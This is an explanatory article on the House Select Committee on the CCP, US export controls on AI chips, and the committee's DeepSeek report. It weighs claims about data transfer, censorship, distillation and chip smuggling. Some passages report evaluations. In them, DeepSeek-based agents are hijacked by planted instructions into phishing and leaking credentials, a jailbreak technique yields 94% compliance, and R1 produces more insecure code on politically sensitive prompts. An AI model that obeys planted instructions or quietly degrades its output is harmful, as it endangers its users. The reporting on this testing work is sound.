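# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and its campaign on AI chips and DeepSeek

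## What the committee is and how it came to work on AI chips

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is a panel of the US House of Representatives that investigates China's ruling party and recommends what the United States should do about it. Its formal title gives its subject as "Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party". The House created it on 10 January 2023. It has 24 seats, a Republican chair and no power to write law. One of its main causes has been AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Its chairmen have wanted fewer of them to reach China. In April 2025 the committee accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of spying, copying American models and using restricted chips from the American designer Nvidia.

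### Creation and leaders

In 2020 Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican minority leader, tried to set up a joint panel on China with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, but the Democrats withdrew. Republicans then formed their own China Task Force under Michael McCaul of Texas, which issued 430 recommendations that September. In October 2022 Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, argued for trying again, saying that China policy was scattered across many House committees and that an independent committee could coordinate it. His argument has some force for chips, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls while the House Armed Services Committee handles the annual defence bill.

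Republicans won the House that November and put the new committee to a vote within days of taking over. The House approved it by 365 to 65. All 219 Republicans who voted supported it, as did 146 Democrats, while 65 Democrats opposed it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 10, 2023* (2023). That much Democratic support was a little unusual, since on the same day the House set up another investigative panel, on the "weaponization" of the federal government, without a single Democratic vote. Some of the Democrats who voted against the China committee feared that it would be too partisan, The Jerusalem Post reported in *New US House creates committee focused on competing with China*. McCaul, by then chairman of Foreign Affairs, welcomed the committee as a continuation of his task force, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's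 *McCaul Applauds Creation of House Select Committee on China* (2023).

Gallagher was the committee's first chairman. He announced in March 2024 that he would leave Congress, and three days later Speaker Mike Johnson named John Moolenaar of Michigan to succeed him (Office of the Speaker, *Speaker Johnson Appoints Congressman John Moolenaar to Lead Select Committee*, 2024). Moolenaar took over in April. From 2023 the committee's leading Democrat was Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, whose title was ranking member because his party was in the minority. On 5 January 2026 he said he would step down later that month (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee*, 2026), and the Office of the House Democratic Leader (2026) named Ro Khanna of California as his replacement the same day. Khanna was one of the committee's original Democrats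 (South China Morning Post, *11 Democrats named to US-China competition panel*).

### What it may and may not do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which founded the committee, gives it no legislative jurisdiction. Unlike a standing (permanent) committee such as Foreign Affairs, it cannot amend a bill or send one to the full House. Its "sole authority" is to investigate and submit policy recommendations, and it may hold public hearings. It must send any legislative proposal it adopts to the relevant standing committees within 30 days, but they are free to ignore it.

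The committee can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, although the word does not appear in that resolution. Except on legislation, the House gave the committee broadly the same authorities as a standing committee, including the power to subpoena. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, confirms this reading in *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The committee, which calls itself the Select Committee on the CCP, delegated the power to its chair in its *Committee Rules*, so the chair can issue a subpoena without a vote. A formal committee report needs a majority vote, and members who disagree may file dissenting views. The House also let the committee study the sources and methods of American intelligence agencies where they bear on its subject, a field that House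 rules otherwise reserve to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence.

The committee does much of this work in private. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions under oath before the chairmen and ranking members of the committee and of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This was a transcribed interview, in which a congressional committee questions a witness in private and keeps a written record. The two chairmen published the transcript three days later, as the committee announced in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

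The committee also expires at the end of each two-year Congress unless the House renews it, because it rests on a separate order. Standing committees belong to the standing rules, which the House customarily readopts with amendments when a new Congress begins. The House renewed the select committee on 3 January 2025 in *H. Res. 5* (2025), its rules package, and a month later the Speaker confirmed Moolenaar as chairman in the Office of the Speaker's *The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar* (2025). When it renewed the committee, the House asked for recommendations on "countering" the Chinese Communist Party's threats, whereas in 2023 it had asked for an investigation of the "status" of the party's progress and its competition with the United States. The present order runs out in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. As of early December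 2026, they had not decided whether to keep the committee.

The committee cannot pass bills of its own. Its members can sponsor legislation as individuals, but a standing committee normally has to take it up. Sponsors therefore often attach their measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress passes it every year. Congress has long used this route for export controls. It enacted the Export Control Reform Act, the statute under which the government controls chip sales today, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

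### How export controls on AI chips work

Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls discussed here, which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and a second list, the Entity List, of foreign companies and people that sellers need a licence to supply. It can also control foreign-made goods if they contain more than a minimal share of American content, and in some cases if they are made with American technology or equipment. This matters for Nvidia because its most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

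A control requires the seller to apply for a licence, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS has set for that product and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will almost always refuse. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that some lawyers describe this policy as effectively barring the export. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application and may still refuse it. BIS can switch from one policy to the other by issuing a final rule, without a vote in Congress or prior public comment, so a chip that was nearly impossible to export can become exportable in a day.

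Which chips need a licence is a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is total processing performance. To calculate it, one takes the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

312 × 16 = 4,992.

In October 2022 BIS set the line at 4,800 and added a second condition, that the chip exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the speed of the links between them matters a good deal. The A100 and the newer H100 met both conditions.

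Nvidia responded by slowing the links to 400 gigabytes a second while leaving the processing power more or less unchanged, and it lawfully sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed the gap in 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition and adding a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip. Without this measure, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips, each below the threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance of about 2,400, roughly a seventh of the H100's, but very fast memory. Fast memory is especially useful for inference, the work of running a finished model to answer users. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this sequence as firms calibrating chips to fall just below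 the thresholds, which seems right. That does not settle whether the thresholds were too loose or did their job by keeping the best chips out.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides case-by-case review for chips that have a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, as an example. Under the rule, shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of the quantity sold for use in the United States, sales may not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. President Donald Trump had announced the policy on 8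 December 2025, with a 25% fee for the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government collects the fee as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

The table sets out the Nvidia chips that figure in the committee's campaign.

| Chip | Rough standing | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020 | BIS restricted it in October 2022 |
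| H100 | Successor to the A100, with about three times its processing score | BIS restricted it in October 2022 |
| H800 | H100 with slower links, made for China | Lawful until BIS restricted it in 2023 |
| H20 | Much weaker H100 with fast memory, made for China | The government halted sales in April 2025, reversed course in July and approved sales in August for 15% of the proceeds |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | Presumption of denial until January 2026; case-by-case review since |
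| Blackwell | The generation after the H200 | The flagship versions exceed the January 2026 limits, so the presumption of denial still applied to them |

The United States has allowed exports of H200s to China, but few have been shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This is partly because Beijing issues its own import licences. The first H200s for the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent arrived only in August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

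### Ways around the controls

Licences govern sales that the government knows about. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful. For instance, a trading company in a third country might order servers for a local data centre and then ship them to China. Diversion is difficult to police, and the Congressional Research Service found that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers in China. A seller's liability also depends largely on what it knew about where its goods would end up. Some members of Congress have accused Nvidia of doing too little to stop diversion.

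Diversion is easily confused with legal ways of buying or using chips. A Chinese company that bought H800s before the 2023 rule did not violate American export controls by doing so. A company that rents time on a chip in a foreign data centre is not importing the chip. The Biden administration proposed limits on that kind of access in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew them.

Chip controls also do little to stop distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which requires anywhere from one to several thousand accounts with the competitor rather than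 a shipment of chips.

### The committee's first work on chips

Under Gallagher, the committee's work on chips was mostly pressing the Commerce Department to act, and it was not limited to Nvidia. In May 2023, China barred operators of its critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. In response, Gallagher called on the department to add Micron's Chinese rival, ChangXin Memory Technologies, to the Entity List. ChangXin was still not on the list in September 2025, when the Congressional Research Service described it as a leader in China's efforts to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

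In January 2024 Gallagher wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, about G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. He asked her department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its alleged ties to Chinese companies with military links. G42 denied the ties. The letter is an early instance of the committee's recurring concern that American technology might reach China through a friendly country.

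Between the two, in December 2023, the committee produced its main policy document of the period, a set of about 150 recommendations on economic relations with China as a whole. The House had given it until the end of that year to submit them. A modest share concerned chips. The committee asked for stronger export controls, as part of a plan to keep American money and technology from helping China's military, and for import duties on older types of chip made in China. The duties were meant to stop subsidised Chinese factories from taking over the market for the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, and had little to do with AI.

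When Gallagher left Congress four months later, the committee was already what the Lincoln Daily News called a "high-profile venue" for recommendations on China. In January 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and the committee then turned its attention to that one company. DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the first American limits.

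## What the committee said about DeepSeek, and how well it holds up

On 16 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a short report that called the company a "profound threat" to national security. The committee made four findings:

1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company.
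2. DeepSeek covertly alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model.
4. The model appears to run on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands that Nvidia could no longer export to China without a licence.

The committee took most of its evidence from news reports, security companies and one chip analyst. It added Chinese corporate filings and what American AI companies told it in private. From the filings it concluded that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company through a partnership that owns 99% of it. Liang also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that put $420 million into DeepSeek and shares a supercomputer with it. This backing is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of DeepSeek as a cheap side project, as CyberScoop pointed out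 in *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*.

The filings are better evidence of who owns DeepSeek than of any state control. Part of the committee's case for ties to the state is that DeepSeek is in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, which the local government runs under the banner of "Xi Jinping Thought", and that Liang studied under a researcher whose work has military uses. Similar evidence could probably link many Chinese technology companies to the state.

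The committee opened its report with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US led China by about three months. Later measurements suggest a longer lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. By late November, DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals had been gradually catching up with the American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

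The committee made two recommendations. The first was to expand export controls, enforce them better and address the risks of Chinese AI models. Its proposed measures included more money for BIS, controls on the H20, limits on remote access to American chips, rewards for whistleblowers, chips that can verify their own location and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. The second was to prepare for "strategic surprise" by monitoring China's progress towards highly advanced AI and planning for its military use. This was partly a precaution in case the first failed, since the committee took DeepSeek's success as a warning that China could innovate quickly despite the controls.

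The committee wrote to Nvidia the same day, asking for information about its sales to China and Southeast Asia to learn whether and how Nvidia's chips had reached DeepSeek. Nvidia replied on X that it follows the government's directions on what it may sell, as PYMNTS reported in *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

### User data

The committee is right that DeepSeek sends users' data to China, where the law obliges companies to share data with the authorities. DeepSeek discloses the transfer in its privacy policy. The data includes chat histories, device details and the way a person types.

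The China Mobile connection is harder to assess. The security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator. The Defense Department lists China Mobile as a Chinese military company, and the Federal Communications Commission barred it from the American market in 2019. The code is evidence that data could travel to China Mobile, but it doesn't show how much did. The committee conceded that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet it then called it "evident" that DeepSeek acts as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". It cited no case in which Chinese authorities had obtained an American's data from DeepSeek. The evidence supports a weaker but still worrying claim, that Chinese authorities could obtain such data if they asked for it.

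The committee also cited researchers who found that DeepSeek sends much of its data without proper encryption. This seems more likely to be carelessness than a deliberate design for spying, because anyone else along the route could read the data too. The committee also found the app's tracking tools suspicious, but CyberScoop noted that many American social media apps contain plenty of them as well. Unlike those apps, however, DeepSeek is subject to Chinese security law.

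All of this concerns DeepSeek's app and website. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run R1 on their own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek.

Running the model privately does not remove every risk. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. The same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for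 the American models. These results support the committee's broader claim that DeepSeek creates security risks for its users, but they are not evidence of spying, since any criminal could exploit the same weaknesses.

### Censorship and the 85% figure

The committee wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its responses on politically sensitive topics "in 85% of cases". Its footnote leads to *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post by Ian Webster, the head of Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. To get the figure, Webster wrote seed questions on subjects the Communist Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. He then used synthetic data generation to extend them to 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each topic, and ran them through R1.

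R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Webster noticed that when it refused a sensitive prompt it skipped this step and produced a stock statement of the party's position. He therefore counted a response as a refusal if the marker that closes the reasoning was missing. About 85% of the responses met this test:

0.85 × 1,360 = 1,156.

Webster said the prompts that R1 did answer were generally "not China-specific enough", so the 85% depends heavily on how well he chose his prompts. Some also went beyond questions about politics. One asked for ways to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Webster had not yet run the same test on American models, so there was no baseline.

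The committee's sentence is a tolerable summary of this test, but the majority's press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), misstates the figure as "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". Read literally, that includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. Nothing in Webster's test supports so broad a claim. The Taipei Times (2025) repeated the error, reporting that "up to 85 percent of responses" were altered or suppressed.

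Even the narrower figure was unstable. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that Ars Technica retried some of Webster's prompts and got detailed answers where he had got refusals. When asked for clandestine ways to fund Tibetan independence protests, R1 wrote a long answer that mostly urged the user to stay within Chinese law.

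The committee's underlying point is nevertheless sound. *R1dacted* (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger R1's censorship, and found the restrictions in copies run on private computers too. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. In a later test with more questions, it found that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was the most censored Chinese model it had examined. When asked in Chinese, that model agreed with roughly 26% of the party's talking points, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

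The censorship also seems to have tightened over time. China Media Project found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of its sensitive questions in Chinese, while R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, gave them to 30%. These percentages are not comparable with Webster's because each tester asked different questions and counted different things.

The committee called the manipulation covert, but Webster thought it crude and easy to bypass, and a stock party statement is not subtle. A better candidate for hidden manipulation came later, in a letter from Moolenaar to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Moolenaar cited the security company CrowdStrike, which had run R1 on its own computers and asked it to write code. When the prompts mentioned subjects that the party considers sensitive, R1 became up to 50% more likely to produce code with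 severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not establish why. It could be deliberate sabotage or an accidental side effect of training the model to treat certain subjects as bad.

### Distillation

The committee relied for this finding on American AI companies, which told it they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. OpenAI gave the most detail. It said DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also saw phrases and patterns of reasoning in R1 that resembled those of its own models.

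R1's resemblance to ChatGPT is the weakest part of the committee's case. In an account quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. It denied intentionally adding OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If this account is true, R1 could sound like ChatGPT without anyone having broken into anything.

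But OpenAI's main allegation is about what DeepSeek's employees did with their accounts, including grading and filtering, which accidental collection from the web cannot explain. OpenAI can know this because it sees how customers use its service, but it is also a competitor with an interest in the outcome. The committee kept OpenAI's letter on file and published only an extract.

In a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions. As Tech Digest reported, OpenAI said they had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Eleven days later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities on an industrial scale.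 Asia Times gives a total of more than 16 million exchanges for all three companies, which is little help in estimating DeepSeek's share.

Two American competitors have now made similar accusations based on their own records, so "highly likely" is a reasonable description of the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models. It is less clear how much of R1's ability came from distillation. The committee called R1 an "imitation", which implies that most of it did, but it had little evidence for this.

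The committee also did not show that the distillation was unlawful. It called it unlawful in its executive summary, but the rule it quoted was a clause in OpenAI's terms of use that forbids customers to use the output to develop competing models. Breaking that clause is a breach of contract, which would allow OpenAI to close the accounts or sue for damages, but it is not in itself a crime, and calling it theft adds nothing to the evidence. The committee cited no statute or court ruling against distillation.

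The alleged methods, such as opening accounts under false identities or defeating technical barriers, might break laws on fraud or computer access, whatever DeepSeek did with the answers. A court would have to look at the particular accounts. A copyright claim is less promising, because American law protects the work of human authors and a model wrote these outputs. On the public evidence, DeepSeek breached the terms of service, but it has not been shown to have broken the law. CyberScoop found the complaint ironic, given that OpenAI and other American companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work. Those lawsuits may affect how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but they have no bearing on whether its allegations are true.

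### Chips

The committee's chip numbers came from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips. Whether these were legal depends on when Nvidia sold them. The cut-off for the A100 and H100 was 26 August 2022, a few weeks before the BIS rule of October. On that day the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export either chip to China, according to the company's securities filing.

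| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 26 August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until BIS restricted it in 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not after 26 August 2022 |

The H20s make up half of the total, and Nvidia could sell them freely when SemiAnalysis made its estimate. The Commerce Department restricted them only around the time the committee's report came out, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted. The committee recommended extending controls to the H20, which suggests that the chip was not yet controlled when the report was written. The H800s were also lawful if DeepSeek bought them before they were restricted, and so were the A100s if High-Flyer bought them before late August 2022, as it probably did.

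So as many as 50,000 of the 60,000 chips may have been bought legally. The suspicion of smuggling rests mainly on the 10,000 H100s. Even for those, the committee wrote only that DeepSeek likely had "access" to them, which a company can get by renting time on chips abroad.

DeepSeek's own account gives a much smaller number. In its paper on V3, the company reported that training took 2.788 million H800 hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That works out at

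2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

The figure describes only one training run, though many people took it to mean that DeepSeek had only about 2,000 chips in total. A developer also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts, other models and answering its users. If DeepSeek had 60,000 chips and ran them all year, they would supply about 526 million chip-hours, of which the V3 run would use roughly half of one percent. (The chips differ in speed, so this comparison is rough.) A company with 60,000 chips or far fewer could truthfully report the V3 figures, so they neither confirm nor refute the SemiAnalysis estimate.

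Independent researchers could not settle the matter either. Two days after the committee's report, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) offered "no technical evidence" that DeepSeek had circumvented export controls. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. They added that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it.

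The committee's evidence of smuggling was circumstantial. The committee pointed out that Singapore accounted for a large part of Nvidia's reported sales but that less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from chips shipped there. Diversion to China could explain this gap, but so could multinational companies ordering through Singapore and taking delivery elsewhere.

The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Its footnotes support a weaker claim. The charge was fraud, and the Reuters headline the committee cited attributes the connection with Nvidia chips to the media. In another Reuters headline in the same notes, a Singaporean minister says the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips.

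The third and fourth findings are also in some tension. The think tank FDD (2026) described distillation as a way for Chinese companies to get around chip controls, since copying a stronger model saves computing power. But the more DeepSeek gained by copying, the fewer secret chips it would have needed to succeed. Both accusations could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

In November 2026, researchers found traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This supports the general claim that restricted hardware is reaching Chinese developers more than the claim that DeepSeek smuggled H100s two years earlier. The developers may have used the chips through overseas data centres. BIS targeted that route the same month by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore,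 Malaysia and three other countries, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

### Firmer wording after the report

The committee's Republicans and Democrats issued separate press releases on the day of the report. On distillation, the majority dropped "highly likely" and stated that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The Democrats' release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), used "likely trained" and left out the 85% figure. But the Democrats were not always more careful. Both releases put the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement" above a claim that chips "may have been obtained" in circumvention of the controls. Both also described DeepSeek's owner as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", a phrase the report had applied to the technology corridor in Hangzhou.

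Only the majority accused Nvidia of "corporate complicity". It said Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had ordered a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the October 2023 restrictions, though the report dates this episode to 2022. Designing a chip to stay within the limits was legal in either year, and the committee really objected to the limits themselves. Huang resigned in November 2026, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*.

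The committee went furthest beyond its report nine days later, in its weekly newsletter. *The Select* (2025) stated that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek and that the company had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". The report contains no evidence that shell companies supplied DeepSeek, and it noted that the Commerce Department was still investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally imported controlled chips.

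### Nvidia's technical help

Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick of 28 January 2026 drew on documents the committee had since obtained from Nvidia. He said Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models far more efficiently and get near-frontier performance out of H800s, which undermined the controls. As proof, he quoted Nvidia's records on the "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million H800 GPU hours used to train V3.

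These quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both appear almost word for word in the V3 paper, where DeepSeek was describing its own work. Nvidia may well have given substantial help, as chip companies commonly do for large customers, but a summary of DeepSeek's paper doesn't show what Nvidia's engineers contributed. If the records are accurate, they also support DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal.

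Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He acknowledged that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time and that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor. But Chinese military bodies later adopted DeepSeek's models, according to procurement records that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had studied. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not foresee this, no seller can reliably certify that chips going to a Chinese company will stay out of military hands. He therefore asked for stricter enforcement of the new H200 rule, even if that stopped H200 exports to China altogether.

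The army's use of DeepSeek is weaker evidence about the company than Moolenaar suggested. Anyone can download the models, so the army, like CrowdStrike, did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. But his argument does not really depend on DeepSeek's intentions. If American chips and engineers help a Chinese company build a better model, and the company gives it away, China's army benefits.

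## Should China be sold advanced AI chips?

The committee's objection to Nvidia's work with DeepSeek applies to almost any sale of advanced chips to China, because the committee believes a seller cannot make such a sale safe by choosing a respectable customer. Nvidia and the Trump administration officials who favour sales reply that China will get chips from somewhere, and that America is better off supplying them.

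### The committee's case

The committee argues that every chip Nvidia sells in China eases a shortage, because China makes fewer AI chips than its companies want and most are weaker than Nvidia's. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, Moolenaar objected that the H200 was far better than anything China could produce and could help it catch up with America in total computing power. He also predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology and then try to drive the company out of the market, in which case the sales would not win Nvidia lasting customers.

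Some evidence suggests that the shortage is real. Deccan Chronicle reported in late November 2026 that American curbs threatened to derail China's AI laboratories despite their recent progress.

The committee also doubts that chips sold for civilian use will stay in civilian hands. After a smuggling indictment in 2025, it wrote on X that "we cannot allow American innovation to fuel Beijing's military ambitions", according to The National (2025). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued against the sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a day before the government published the H200 rule. The public evidence that China's army uses Chinese AI models is fairly good, but the evidence on how many American chips the army depends on is much weaker.

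### The case for selling

Huang has long argued that export controls strengthen the Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Warns US Lawmakers* reports that he told House members in a closed meeting in May 2025 that the controls were helping Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gain ground. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will probably buy from Huawei, which then has more money for its next chip and more customers to test it.

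Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another company's hardware is slow and expensive. The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* reported that Huang wants American technology to be the global standard and says half of the world's AI developers are in China. If those developers learn to work on Huawei's chips, they could make Huawei a serious competitor in other countries too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a version of this argument to CNBC in July 2025, saying the plan was to keep Chinese developers hooked on American technology while withholding Nvidia's best chips.

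Nvidia's supporters add that revenue from China pays for American research. Nvidia expected to lose billions of dollars from the H20 restrictions of April 2025, and Huang said the following month that the controls had cut its share of the Chinese market nearly in half. But Nvidia can evidently fund its research without Chinese customers. In May 2026 it reported record results while forecasting no revenue from China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

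Ben Thompson, an independent analyst who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 for letting China buy finished chips while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. China would then stay dependent on foreign factories and have a harder time building its own. This argument seems better than Huang's because it doesn't rely on Chinese companies continuing to buy from Nvidia once they have an alternative.

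Both sides assume China wants to make its own chips. They disagree about whether buying Nvidia's chips would slow that effort, and whether the delay would be worth the computing power China gained in the meantime.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, as the committee wanted, but reversed the decision in July. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the restriction had been right, because the H20 was better than the chips China could make in quantity and would help train models for China's military. In August the government agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. Krishnamoorthi, then the ranking member, complained that this put a price on national security, and Moolenaar objected that it gave officials a financial reason to approve exports.

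China then reportedly blocked imports of the H20. The National linked this to a Chinese investigation into alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider tamper with the chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors.

On 3 December 2025, after meeting Trump, Huang told reporters he did not know whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Trump announced the sales five days later. The rule that followed in January was stricter than his announcement suggested. The conditions in the Federal Register cap volume, rule out military users, and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sellers must also show that they are not taking factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The committee accepted none of this as a reason to sell, and Moolenaar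 asked for enforcement strict enough to stop the exports if necessary.

The dispute crosses party lines, since the committee's Republican chairman opposed a Republican president. Within days of Trump's announcement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called for Huang and Lutnick to testify, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). In June 2026 Huang turned down her invitation and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reported. Warren said Nvidia's chips were being used for military purposes in China.

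Khanna, the committee's ranking member since January 2026, is in a more delicate position, because Nvidia's home city of Santa Clara is in his district. The ranking members of both House committees took part in Huang's December interview, but Republican chairmen signed the letters demanding his testimony and issued the harshest statements about it.

### How many chips China gets

China has bought few H200s so far, and the 100,000 chips in each of the ByteDance and Tencent licences are only a ceiling.

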